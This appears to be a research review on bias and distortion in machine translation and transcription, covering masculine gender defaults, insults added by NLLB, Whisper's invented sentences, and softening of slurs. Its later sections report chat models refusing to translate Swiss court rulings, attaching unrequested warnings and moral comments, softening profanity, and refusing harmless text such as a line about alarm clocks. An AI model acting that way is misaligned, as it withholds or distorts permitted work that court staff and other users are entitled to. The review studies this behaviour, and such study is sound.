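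In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the newest commercial models in this group of studies. They adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences, had the systems translate these into Spanish and French, and compared the gender given to each occupation with employment figures for the Basque Country. All 15 systems favoured masculine forms. The most extreme case was housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women. The Spanish translations used masculine forms for them about 24 times as often as the employment figures would predict. GPT-5 was among the systems closest to the real proportions for housekeepers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek were among the furthest away.

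OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to minimal, so these results may not hold for current systems. But the results show that the masculine default persisted in models much newer and larger than those in the other studies.

Murillo and colleagues also tested the opposite direction by writing masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and having the systems translate them into Basque, where the gender distinction largely disappears. Most differences in translation quality between the two versions were small and not statistically significant. The systems weren't generally worse at translating text about women, and the strong skew appeared only where they had to choose a gender.

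### From output rates to probabilities

Output counts overstate a model's prior when the software always picks the most likely word, a method called greedy decoding. If a model gives *el* a probability of 60% and *la* 40% before a Spanish job title, all 100 translations of 100 such sentences will be masculine.

Counting across many occupations doesn't remove the problem. If a model leans 60/40 toward the masculine for 85 occupations and 60/40 toward the feminine for 15, greedy decoding gives 85% masculine output, about the same as Llama 2's Prior Bias. But the average masculine probability is only 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.57. Prior Bias is a share of finished translations, so despite its name it doesn't measure the learned prior directly. A score of 85% could reflect a strong or a weak expectation, depending on how the software picks words.

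One remedy is to translate the same sentence many times, with the software picking words at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the masculine form has a 60% probability and the feminine 40%, about 77 of 128 translations would be masculine, and the number would usually fall between 66 and 88.

The other remedy is to read the probabilities from the model, if its developer makes them available. Suppose *el* has a probability of 0.48 and *la* 0.32, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to words that show no gender, such as *su* ("his", "her" or "their"). One calculation then gives the masculine share, 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32), or 60%.

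Models build long words out of pieces, and *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) found that feminine job titles tend to be split into more pieces than masculine ones, which makes their probabilities awkward to compare. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) uses the article instead of the job title, and checks that it agrees with the noun in Italian, Spanish and French. This doesn't work when the article is French *l'*, which is the same for both genders.

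*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) compared the probabilities that English models gave to "he" and "she" in the blank of sentences like "[blank] said: 'I am emotional'". According to the paper, a higher probability for "he" doesn't by itself show a preference, because "he" may be the more probable word whatever the statement. Its bias score therefore compares the ratio of the two probabilities for stereotypically male statements with the ratio for stereotypically female ones.

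The method of picking words makes a large difference to how often a translation contains "she". In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) translated German into English with random sampling and with beam search, which keeps several partial translations going and looks for the most probable whole. Where the correct translation contained "she", sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%.

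That comparison wasn't quite fair. Beam search gives better translations, so they matched the overall quality by using a model with far less training for it, and some of the gap may come from that. But with fully trained models, beam search still exaggerated whichever pronoun was already more frequent, and this didn't always favour men. In translation from English into German, it increased the share of *sie* ("she", "they" or "you"), which is more common in the training text than *er* ("he").

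Sometimes a model's probabilities are as lopsided as its output. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, sampled 128 translations of each sentence from OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair", the noun for "mechanic" was masculine in every sample in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. If the feminine had a probability of even 3%, it would be absent from all 128 samples only about 2% of the time. Their sampling method discards very improbable words, so the feminine's true probability may be slightly above zero, but the software was clearly not exaggerating a 60/40 split.

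When "she" replaced "they" in the source, the mechanic was feminine in 43 of the 128 Spanish translations and 72 of the 128 Ukrainian ones. The pronoun had an effect, but the model still did not follow it in about two thirds of the Spanish translations.

How often a model uses each gender also varies with the instruction. *FairTranslate* (2025), a study of English-to-French translation, found that its prompting methods reduced the share of feminine job titles from Mistral-7B and Llama 3.3 70B. A rate measured with one prompt and one decoding method applies to that set-up, and researchers need to test several set-ups to learn much about the model.

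### The masculine as grammatical default

Grammatical convention could explain much of this. In Spanish, *los investigadores* can mean male researchers or researchers in general, and someone who doesn't know a doctor's sex may well write *el médico*. Murillo and colleagues accept that the masculine preference partly reflects this convention. A model could follow it without associating doctors with men.

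The convention is even stronger in other languages. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites a survey of Icelandic in which 381 of 394 occupation terms were masculine. Masculine agreement with such nouns is correct whatever the person's gender, and the paper criticises a test of gender bias for using feminine forms that don't exist. Russians use the masculine word for "doctor", *vrach*, for women too because the feminine *vrachikha* is rude. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found translations that combined a masculine noun with a feminine verb, as Russian allows. A program that checks only the noun would wrongly record that these translations had lost the woman's gender.

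Given this objection, we can learn little about what a model associates with particular jobs from the overall rate alone, such as 85% masculine output in Italian. But a purely grammatical convention should apply to nurses as much as to mechanics, so we can look at how the rate varies between occupations.

Murillo and colleagues calculated the correlation between the share of feminine forms for each occupation and women's share of the actual jobs. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a system that made every occupation 30 percentage points more masculine than it really is would still score a perfect 1. In translation into Spanish, GPT-5 scored 0.49, Google Translate 0.39 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.19. Squaring these figures shows that employment can account for about 24% of the variation between occupations for GPT-5 and 4% for Claude. The convention might explain most of Claude's choices,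 but it can't explain GPT-5's pattern.

Nurses were the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine in both Spanish and French. The systems did the opposite with housekeepers, although housekeepers are also nearly all women and both languages allow the masculine for either job. Neither the masculine default in grammar nor accurate knowledge of the labour market predicts this difference. Perhaps the feminine word for "nurse" is common enough in Spanish and French text to outweigh the default, while the feminine word for "housekeeper" is not.

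The paired sentences give similar evidence. Of the occupations Llama 2 translated correctly for both "he" and "she", 73% were stereotypically female. It rarely used both forms for stereotypically male occupations and never wrote *la meccanica* for a woman mechanic, although Italian grammar permits the feminine and the source required it.

Translation into English is a useful check because English nouns don't force a choice of gender. English does have an old convention of using "he" for an unknown person, and plenty of training text must follow it. That could explain some of Google Translate's male pronouns in 2018, but not the gap between engineering and healthcare. It also can't explain "He runs faster", because a generic "he" can't refer to Sally. In Zahraei and Emami's items about leadership, Google Translate used male pronouns 5.9 times as often as female ones, and GPT-4 used them 4.3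 times as often. Both still favored male pronouns in the items about traits associated with women, but the ratios fell to 2.8 and 1.5.

Models can also default to male when they aren't translating and no grammatical rule calls for it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models on images of people at work whose gender was unclear. When asked to describe what the person was doing, most of the models avoided gender almost completely. When asked to guess whether the person was male or female, all four chose male for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. So grammar can't be the only source of the male default, even if it strengthens that default in Spanish.

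The variation between jobs is a better guide to what a system has learned about them, but it may not match the real workforce. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, compared Google Translate's English versions of Hungarian sentences with employment statistics and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians regard as masculine or feminine. The translations were closer to the survey than to the statistics, as we might expect from a system that learned about jobs from what people write.

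## Insults in translations and invented sentences in transcripts

A translator writing in Spanish has to choose between a male and a female nurse, but no language requires a translator to add an insult, as Instagram's system did when it put "terrorists" into the translation of a harmless text. A transcript doesn't need a sentence that nobody spoke, either. Some of these additions are vile, but a system can produce them without hostility, because it learned from badly matched examples or because it got little information from the source and wrote something likely instead.

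### Added toxicity

Meta's No Language Left Behind project, which produced the NLLB-200 translation model, uses the term *added toxicity* for offensive language in a translation whose source had none. To find it, the project's researchers compiled lists of swear words, insults, hateful terms and sexual terms in 200 languages. A program flags a translation if it contains any word on the list for that language.

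In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) distinguish mistranslations from hallucinations, which are words that correspond to nothing in the source. When the system translated "I love being chubby" into French, it wrote a word for "fat", which is close enough, and then added a vulgar noun, which they call a hallucination. When it translated "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into Catalan, it replaced "gangly" with a crude insult, which they call a mistranslation. The Catalan insult suggests that the system had learned a wrong equivalent for an unusual word. The French noun looks more like a continuation of the French words before it, with little influence from the English.

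The researchers tested a large version of the project's own model by having it translate HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences, into 164 languages. The sentences put nearly 600 descriptions of people into fixed templates, as in "I am a disabled parent." The descriptions cover 13 attributes, such as ability, race and sexual orientation. The program flagged none of the English sentences, but it flagged between 0% and 5% of the translations, depending on the language, with an average of 0.36%. The range stops at 5% partly because the researchers had removed any language above that level, on the grounds that its word list was faulty.

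The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. It exceeded 2% in Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. All of these except Tswana and Indonesian are "low-resource" languages, for which fewer than about a million translated sentence pairs are publicly available.

Among the attributes, sexual orientation had a rate of 1.5%, gender and sex 0.7%, and ability 0.4%. Nonsense words such as "blicket" and "coodle", which don't describe anyone, had the highest rate, 3.0%. But some of the nonsense words resemble real slang; "doff", for example, is close to a South African word for "stupid".

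Native-speaking linguists then checked every flagged sentence in eight of the languages. They confirmed all 1,827 in Spanish and all but one of the 898 in French. But 29 of the 49 in Simplified Chinese and 427 of the 1,192 in Western Persian were false alarms, because the flagged words were harmless in context. The linguists also checked up to 300 unflagged sentences per language for forms of listed words the program had missed, and found them in at most 2.9%. They did not count offensive words that were missing from the lists. A ranking of languages therefore partly reflects the quality of their word lists.

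### Weak reading and bad sentence pairs

*Source contribution* is an estimate of how much a word in a translation depends on the source rather than on the words already written. Costa-jussà and colleagues measured it with a method called ALTI+, which estimates how much each input word contributed at each layer of the model and combines these estimates into a share for every source word and every word already written. If the English words' shares for the vulgar French noun add up to 30%, and the French words before it account for the other 70%, the source contribution is 30%.

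They treated anything below 40% as a likely hallucination, partly because offensive words were especially common there. The average was 39.0% for all words and 37.5% for offensive ones. The gap was even smaller among words that translated the description of the person, with averages of 40.7% for inoffensive words and 40.1% for offensive ones. Nearly half of the offensive words (45.6%) were above 40%, so many of them look like wrong word choices rather than hallucinations.

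The abstract reports a significant correlation between source contribution and toxicity in 84% of the languages, which sounds stronger than it is. The test behind that figure only checks for a difference, in either direction, between the typical source contributions of offensive and inoffensive words. A second test found that low contributions were more common among the offensive words in 59% of the languages. With hundreds of thousands of sentences per language, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that source contribution "may play some small role".

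The signal was somewhat clearer when the researchers also checked whether translations were stable. If we replace "parent" with "neighbour" in a sentence about a disabled parent, the word for "disabled" should stay much the same. Where it varied and the source contribution was low, 0.60% of translations had an offensive word in place of the description, twice the overall rate of 0.30%. The pattern was strongest in the languages with the most added toxicity. This supports the idea that models add insults when they rely too little on the source, especially in those languages, but about 78% of the offensive translations fell outside this unstable, low-contribution group.

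Insults were also no more common in the languages that the model translated worst. The correlation between a language's translation quality and its rate of added toxicity was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The high rates in Yoruba and Luo have a narrower cause. Most of the flagged words in those languages corresponded to part of the template rather than to the description of the person. That part was almost always "worst", as in "I think disabled parents are the worst", so the same offensive word would have appeared whichever group the sentence named.

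The best evidence about causes is an experiment in the paper's appendix. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small translation systems from English into eight languages, once on the full data and once without the sentence pairs in which one side had more listed words than the other. Such a pair might match a mild English line with a film subtitle containing a swear word. Removing these pairs cut flagged outputs from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish, from 7,168 to 966 in French and from 3,697 to 70 in Kinyarwanda. Translation quality fell by no more than half a point on a 100-point scale.

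Only the training data had changed, so mismatched pairs must have caused most of the added toxicity in these systems, though not all of it. When the researchers removed every pair with a listed word on either side, the French system still produced 1,182 flagged outputs, perhaps by assembling the words from smaller pieces. But a developer could remove most of the insults by cleaning the data, without addressing the system's "attitude" to the people in the sentences.

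### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Its encoder converts the audio into a numerical representation. Its decoder is a language model that writes the transcript using that representation and the words it has already written. The decoder can therefore make the same mistake as a translation model, continuing its own text when the recording provides too little information.

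*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on almost 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to speak. The 437 speakers, some with aphasia and some without, told fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. They looked for segments whose two Whisper transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked these by hand.

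One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper continued this like a recipe. In April it added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. It also added a sexual assault to a story about a girl whose father rescues her cat, and several killings to a description of a boy with an umbrella.

Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses anything Whisper invented identically both times. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful: 19% involved violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% made up facts such as names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% had what they call false authority, with some passages in more than one category. Their definition of "harmful" is broad. False authority includes "Thank you for watching!" at the end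 of a line about Cinderella, which is much less serious than an invented assault.

The violent passages show that Whisper had learned to continue some stories violently. The study doesn't show whether Whisper does this more often than its training text does in similar stories, because it didn't compare the two. Either way, an invented killing in a court record could do serious damage.

OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again in December, it still invented text in 12 of them. Services from five rival companies invented nothing comparable on the same segments, but the comparison was unfair to Whisper because the researchers had chosen segments on which it had failed. The same team also tested six services on a newly prepared set of AphasiaBank recordings. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*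 (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only Whisper's transcripts contained inventions, though those transcripts date from October 2023, before the update.

Further training can remove much of the problem. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper for word-for-word transcription that produced no harmful invented text on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had identified, although it got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them.

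### What Whisper writes over silence

A recording without speech should produce an empty transcript, so any words in it are insertions. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such recordings, including animal noises, street sounds and silence. The model produced text for 40.3% of them.

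Whisper often wrote the same few phrases. "Thank you" made up about 25% of the outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" and "subtitles by the Amara.org community" each made up about 0.5%. Whisper did respond to a few of the sounds, and "meow" was slightly more common than the Amara credit. But when the researchers cut or extended a recording, Whisper usually wrote something different, so the sound alone did not determine the text.

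The subtitle credit is better evidence of where Whisper learned its invented sentences than "thank you", which people often say aloud. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" is a written credit from a site where volunteers subtitle videos, and hardly anyone speaks it. It tends to appear when nobody is speaking, and Whisper almost certainly learned to produce it during music or silence from subtitle files that placed it there. The same thing happens in other languages. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcribed conversations, and one transcript ended with the German for "Subtitles by" and a name.

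In the Bayesian terms used earlier, silence provides little evidence, so Whisper's output depends mostly on its prior. Here that is a prior for what subtitles contain when nobody is talking, so we shouldn't conclude from these outputs that Whisper would predict thanks to the viewers at the end of an ordinary conversation.

Whisper still invents words in the versions people use now. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3, which still has about 4.6 million downloads a month, wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. These rates are much higher than the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found, but the two studies used different recordings and settings. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three of Zolkepli's rates rise to 100%.

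Zolkepli also tried to train the model out of this habit. One method is to give it speechless recordings with blank transcripts. The developers of a Malay version of Whisper had already included speechless audio in its training, and it wrote words for only 9.3% of the clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the version they started from. But it had also become worse at transcribing the stock phrases when someone really said them, getting 41.1% right instead of 68.0%. The training seems to have made it more likely to leave transcripts blank, rather than better at telling silence from speech.

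Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of voices saying the stock phrases. Across 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included these recordings, the recordings reduced the words written over real speechless audio in 31 pairs and improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and got 82.7% of the spoken phrases right, up from 69.8% before training, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of the real speechless clips.

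This shows that training examples can change the behaviour, but not that they caused it, since new training can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. The filtering experiment on translation is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers removed the suspect data before training began. For Whisper, the main evidence that training data caused the behaviour is the wording of the credits.

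Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, looked for the fault inside the model by examining the encoder's internal activity while it processed recordings without speech. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then used a simple classifier to predict from the features which recordings would make Whisper invent text. Given one recording that did and one that didn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to do so about 80% of the time for large-v3, averaged over the encoder's layers. A few dozen features were enough for nearly the best result.

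They then pushed ten of these features in the opposite direction while Whisper was running. The failure rate of large-v3 fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. Its error rate rose from 2.11% to 3.70% on an English test and from 9.29% to 59.92% on a Chinese one, so the change clearly made ordinary transcription worse too. They also counted a recording as a failure if Whisper's own scores classed it as speech, without examining the text. The features may therefore show when Whisper mistakes noise for a voice, rather than when it is about to invent a particular sentence.

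Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) used a similar method on Whisper's decoder in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*. They compared the decoder's activity on speechless clips that produced text with its activity on clips that correctly produced none, and found the main directions in which the two differed. They then removed those directions whenever Whisper's own estimate suggested there was no speech, which reduced the average rate of invented transcripts from 31.31% to 3.74%. With this change, Whisper wrongly rejected between 0.41% and 9.97% of real speech, depending on the model and the test.

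In both studies, a small part of Whisper's activity strongly affects whether it writes anything when given noise. Neither study explains why it writes a subtitle credit rather than something else, which depends on what it learned to write for noise.

### Whether one group fares worse

To find out whether a system treats a group worse, we need to change the group and keep everything else the same. HolisticBias puts every description into the same templates, so differences in sentence form can't explain why the rate was higher for sexual orientation than for ability. Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't easily explain it either, because "gay" and "lesbian" are common English words and the system often translated both offensively. It had probably learned to associate these words with offensive ones in other languages.

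But comparing descriptions still means comparing words, and "queer" can be a neutral description or an insult. The system sometimes chose a slur for it in Spanish. Of the 780 sentences containing the word, it produced an offensive translation in 374 in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French and 24 in Catalan. The same model made all of these translations, so a general hostility to queer people would not explain why French had nine times as many as Catalan, but differences in the sentence pairs for each language could. The nouns with the highest rates of added toxicity were words for parents and grandparents, which is another reason not to read hostility into such figures.

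In transcription, Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, in 1.7% of their segments compared with 1.2% of other speakers'. Pauses are a likely reason. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others, and segments with more silence were more likely to produce inventions. Barański and colleagues showed that silence can cause inventions by adding it to 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Stock phrases or repetitions appeared in 17.1% of the altered versions.

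But pauses don't seem to explain the whole difference. Koenecke and colleagues also compared segments with similar amounts of silence and similar speaking speeds, from speakers of similar age, gender, race and education. About 2% of the segments from speakers with aphasia had inventions in their transcripts, compared with 0.6% from speakers without it. (The paper prints these as 0.02% and 0.006%, but either would be less than one of the 2,352 segments.) In a later study by Mei and colleagues, 53 of the 56 confirmed inventions were in transcripts of people with aphasia, who accounted for 70% of the segments. After adjusting for pauses, background noise, length and the speaker's background, the odds of an invention were still about 4.5 times as high for speakers with aphasia. The team checked only some of the transcripts by hand, so the true number of inventions may be higher.

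This comes close to holding audio quality fixed, and it shows that Whisper worked less well for these speakers. It doesn't show that the model is hostile to people with aphasia. Their speech can include broken-off words, restarts and wrong words, which make a recording harder to interpret but which a measure of silence doesn't capture. Most of the inventions were also about other things, such as recipes and Cinderella.

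A better test of hostility would look at what the system adds about a group, rather than how often it fails on the group's speech. Researchers could have one voice read the same sentences about a neighbour, with the same pauses and background noise, changing only whether the neighbour is Polish, Norwegian or Palestinian. They could also give the sentences to a translation system as text, using several names for each group so that the result didn't depend on one ambiguous word. If insults appeared more often for one group across many sentences and several languages, a few bad sentence pairs or a noisy recording would no longer be a good explanation. The system would have learned to link that group with abuse, at least when translating or transcribing.

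## Moral comments, warnings and softened language

Chat assistants can also change a source by adding disapproval or toning it down. When a model translates a witness statement, it may warn that the content is upsetting, condemn the accused, or replace an obscenity with a politer word. The evidence mostly suggests that these changes come from post-training, but it doesn't show whether models tend to moralise in general or only add warnings to certain topics.

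### Warnings on criminal cases

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. The court's criminal cases describe violence and sexual offences in detail, and the models regularly refuse to process them or add warnings nobody requested. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues built a test from public rulings to measure this behaviour (*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, 2026). They point out that court staff could see such a warning as an attempt to influence their view of the case.

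The researchers collected more than 15,000 rulings issued since 2000 and kept long paragraphs with at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. That left 648 passages. Three language models compared these in pairs for severity, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. Choosing passages that models had refused would have made the results depend on which models were used to choose them.

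Of the 100 originals, 71 were in German and 29 in French. Grok 4.3, which the researchers picked for its weak safeguards, translated them so that every passage existed in German, French, Italian and English. The researchers put each of the 400 texts into 13 prompts, six asking for a translation and seven for a summary. Each prompt gave a bare instruction, such as "Translate the following passage into French", written in the language of the source or the output. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered each of the 5,200 prompts three times. Three other language models then judged by majority vote whether each answer contained a refusal or a warning.

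| Model | Refusals, translation | Warnings, translation | Refusals, summary | Warnings, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 8.2% |

Gemma 4 refused about as often as Qwen3 but put a warning on more than a quarter of its translations, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed. In one published example, Gemma's summary calls the offence "horrific" and the topic "deeply disturbing", then addresses the reader directly. GPT-OSS often refused but never added a warning, so models that refuse more don't necessarily warn more.

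These rates apply only to the most disturbing passages. When the researchers checked summaries of all 648 passages, refusals and warnings were rare outside the 100 most severe. The true rate of warnings may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because the judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and could have missed a warning at the end of a long translation.

Given the same prompt, a model could add a warning on one attempt and translate without one on the next. For 81% of the combinations of prompt and model, none of the three attempts produced a refusal or a warning. Fewer than a third of the remaining combinations produced one on all three attempts. A single translation, with or without a warning, is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

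### More warnings when English is involved

How often the models added warnings depended heavily on the output language. Gemma attached them to 41.2% of its translations into English, but to 23.4% of those into French, 21.4% into German and 20.2% into Italian. Apertus added them to 20.4% of its translations into English and 2.3% of those into Italian. Refusals followed a different pattern, with Llama refusing 13.6% of requests for a French translation and only 1.9% of those for a German one.

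The passages describe the same events in every language, so their content can't explain these gaps. Wuhrmann and colleagues think the developers applied safety training unevenly across languages, which would make each model most cautious in the languages its training covered most. For the warnings, English may well be one of those languages.

Six of the 12 possible pairs of source and output language included English. As a further check, the rate for the other six can be calculated from the published averages by subtraction.

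| Model | Warnings, into English | Warnings, from English | Warnings, no English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 41.2% | 35.2% | about 15% |
| Llama 3.3 | 12.8% | 14.3% | about 5% |
| Apertus | 20.4% | 4.9% | about 3.5% |

All three models added the fewest warnings when the translation didn't involve English. For Gemma and Llama, English in the source had nearly as much effect as English in the output, or slightly more. For Apertus, almost the whole effect came from English in the output.

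Some of this is due to the instruction, which was in English only if the source or the output was. When Gemma translated to or from English, it added warnings 44% of the time if the instruction was in English and about 32% of the time if it wasn't. But 32% is still about twice its rate for translations without any English.

Machine translation may also have affected the results. All the English and Italian passages were Grok's translations of rulings, so their wording may have been harsher or milder than the court's. Although this applies to both languages, Gemma and Llama added fewer warnings when translating from Italian than from English.

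These results are consistent with the models having learned the habit mainly from English examples, although the study did not examine their training data. The behaviour also depends heavily on things with no moral significance. In the most tightly controlled comparison, the researchers kept the passage and the output language fixed and changed only the language of the instruction. Writing the instruction in the source language rather than the output language multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS.

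### Why softening is hard to score

Softening is harder for judges to identify than a warning, which is extra text, because they have to decide whether a phrase is as harsh as the one it replaces. Wuhrmann and colleagues asked their judges to flag answers that deliberately left out or toned down explicit details, but the judges disagreed so much that the researchers dropped the measure.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between judges. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement can be very high. If each judge flags 1% of translations at random, any two will agree about 98% of the time, because both leave most translations unflagged. On translations by Llama, kappa was 0.98 for refusals and 0.80 for warnings, but only 0.05 for softening.

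The judges hardly ever flagged softening in translations, so it may have been rare, hard to recognise, or both. Agreement was better on summaries, at 0.40, but still poor. A summary has to leave things out, and the judges disagreed about whether an omitted detail was ordinary shortening or softening.

The researchers also asked the judges to flag moralising, defined as judgmental commentary on the acts or people, including condemnation and advice to the reader. They set that label aside too, so the benchmark gives no rate for moral comment. Gemma's "horrific" could count as part of a warning, a moral judgement, or both. The 26.5% in the table is the rate of warnings, and we can't tell how many of those also included moral judgement. The researchers did not check any of the labels against human ratings.

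### How far GPT-4o-mini softens a paraphrase

Human raters measured softening more directly in a study of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 599 expressions from dictionaries, many of them slurs against women and against black, gay and transgender people. They found 23,347 sentences on the web that contained these expressions and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one three times. The whole instruction was "Paraphrase the following sentence". The model refused only 232 times in 70,041 attempts.

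GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of a sentence that used a slur to address someone. Two replaced the slur with "individual" and the third dropped it. One of the three kept a vulgar term from later in the sentence, while the other two replaced it with clinical wording. The model did not always remove offensive words, but all three paraphrases were milder than the original.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers sampled 1,250 originals and one paraphrase of each. Ten native English speakers with research or teaching experience in linguistics rated them on a four-point scale, without being told which sentences were paraphrases. Each sentence went to two raters.

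| Rating of the original | Paraphrases with the same rating | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1, formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| 2, informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| 3, derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| 4, taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

The harsher the original, the further the paraphrase moved toward polite language. About half of the taboo sentences (51.6%) came out as merely informal.

Part of the shift at the extremes would appear even if GPT-4o-mini changed nothing. A taboo sentence is already at the top of the scale, so any change in its rating has to be downward, and a polite sentence can only move up. Ratings also contain error, which causes regression toward the mean. The sentences rated 4 will include a few that a rater happened to find worse than most people would, and another rater would probably give those a 3.

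Researchers could remove this effect by using the second rating of each original. They would choose the sentences that one linguist rated 4, then take the other linguist's ratings of them as the starting point. If those ratings averaged 3.5 and the paraphrases averaged 2.3, the real shift would be 1.2 points instead of 1.7.

But rating error can't explain the whole result. If the paraphrases were no milder than the originals, about as many pairs would move from informal to taboo as from taboo to informal, and the same would hold for any other two levels. Ferrara and colleagues tested for this symmetry and clearly rejected it (p < 0.0001). The softening is real, but the averages for taboo and derogatory sentences probably exaggerate it.

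We would also need to know how people respond to the same instruction. Anyone who paraphrases a sentence containing a slur has to keep the slur or replace it, and many replacements are milder. If human paraphrases of these sentences also moved down by a point, most of the shift would come from the task. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the shift to alignment, the part of training that steers a model away from harmful language. That is plausible, but they tested only one model and didn't compare it with human writers or with a version without that training.

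The result would have been much less certain if language models had replaced the linguists. Six open models rated the same sentences, and they matched the linguists' ratings between 35% and 52% of the time. Their estimates of the shift for taboo sentences ranged from −0.60 to −2.33, so the apparent amount of softening could vary almost fourfold depending on which model did the rating.

Softening also occurs in translation. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) tested three models on social media posts in English and French. Google's Gemma 2 tended to soften profanity. It translated a vulgar French complaint about being woken up as "a rough awakening", where the human translator had written "a pain in the ass of a wake-up".

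The guidelines for all four collections of posts told human translators to keep swear words, so the softer wording differed from the human translations of the same posts. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave Gemma similar guidelines, it wrote "a shitty wake-up", so the default was evidently easy to change, at least in this case. But the instructions about profanity sometimes led Gemma to add swear words that the source did not contain.

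Some researchers now try to prevent softening through the prompt. For example, *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech in Urdu, uses a translation prompt with instructions to preserve the tone and intensity exactly and not to "soften or sanitise". Results from prompts like this may be a poor guide to how a model translates when someone pastes in a post and asks for it in English.

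### Comments and refusals in ordinary translation

The Swiss rulings and the slurs were chosen to be difficult. The 2024 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, used more ordinary texts from news, speech, literature and social media. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined translations of these texts by eight general-purpose models into eight languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged answers that contained a refusal, several alternative translations or added commentary, and a manual check found that about 90% of the flags were correct.

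Six of the eight models refused to translate some texts, while GPT-4 and Aya 23 almost never did. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for only 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most sensitive to harmful or copyrighted content. It declined to translate one phrase into Russian because the phrase contained profanity and might encourage unsafe behaviour. It then offered to translate "a different, more neutral phrase" instead, an offer that counts as an insertion.

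Many refusals were unrelated to morals. Most of what Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large refused was text such as web addresses and fragments of code. Claude refused a line of dialogue about alarm clocks, saying it might be a copyrighted quotation or song lyric.

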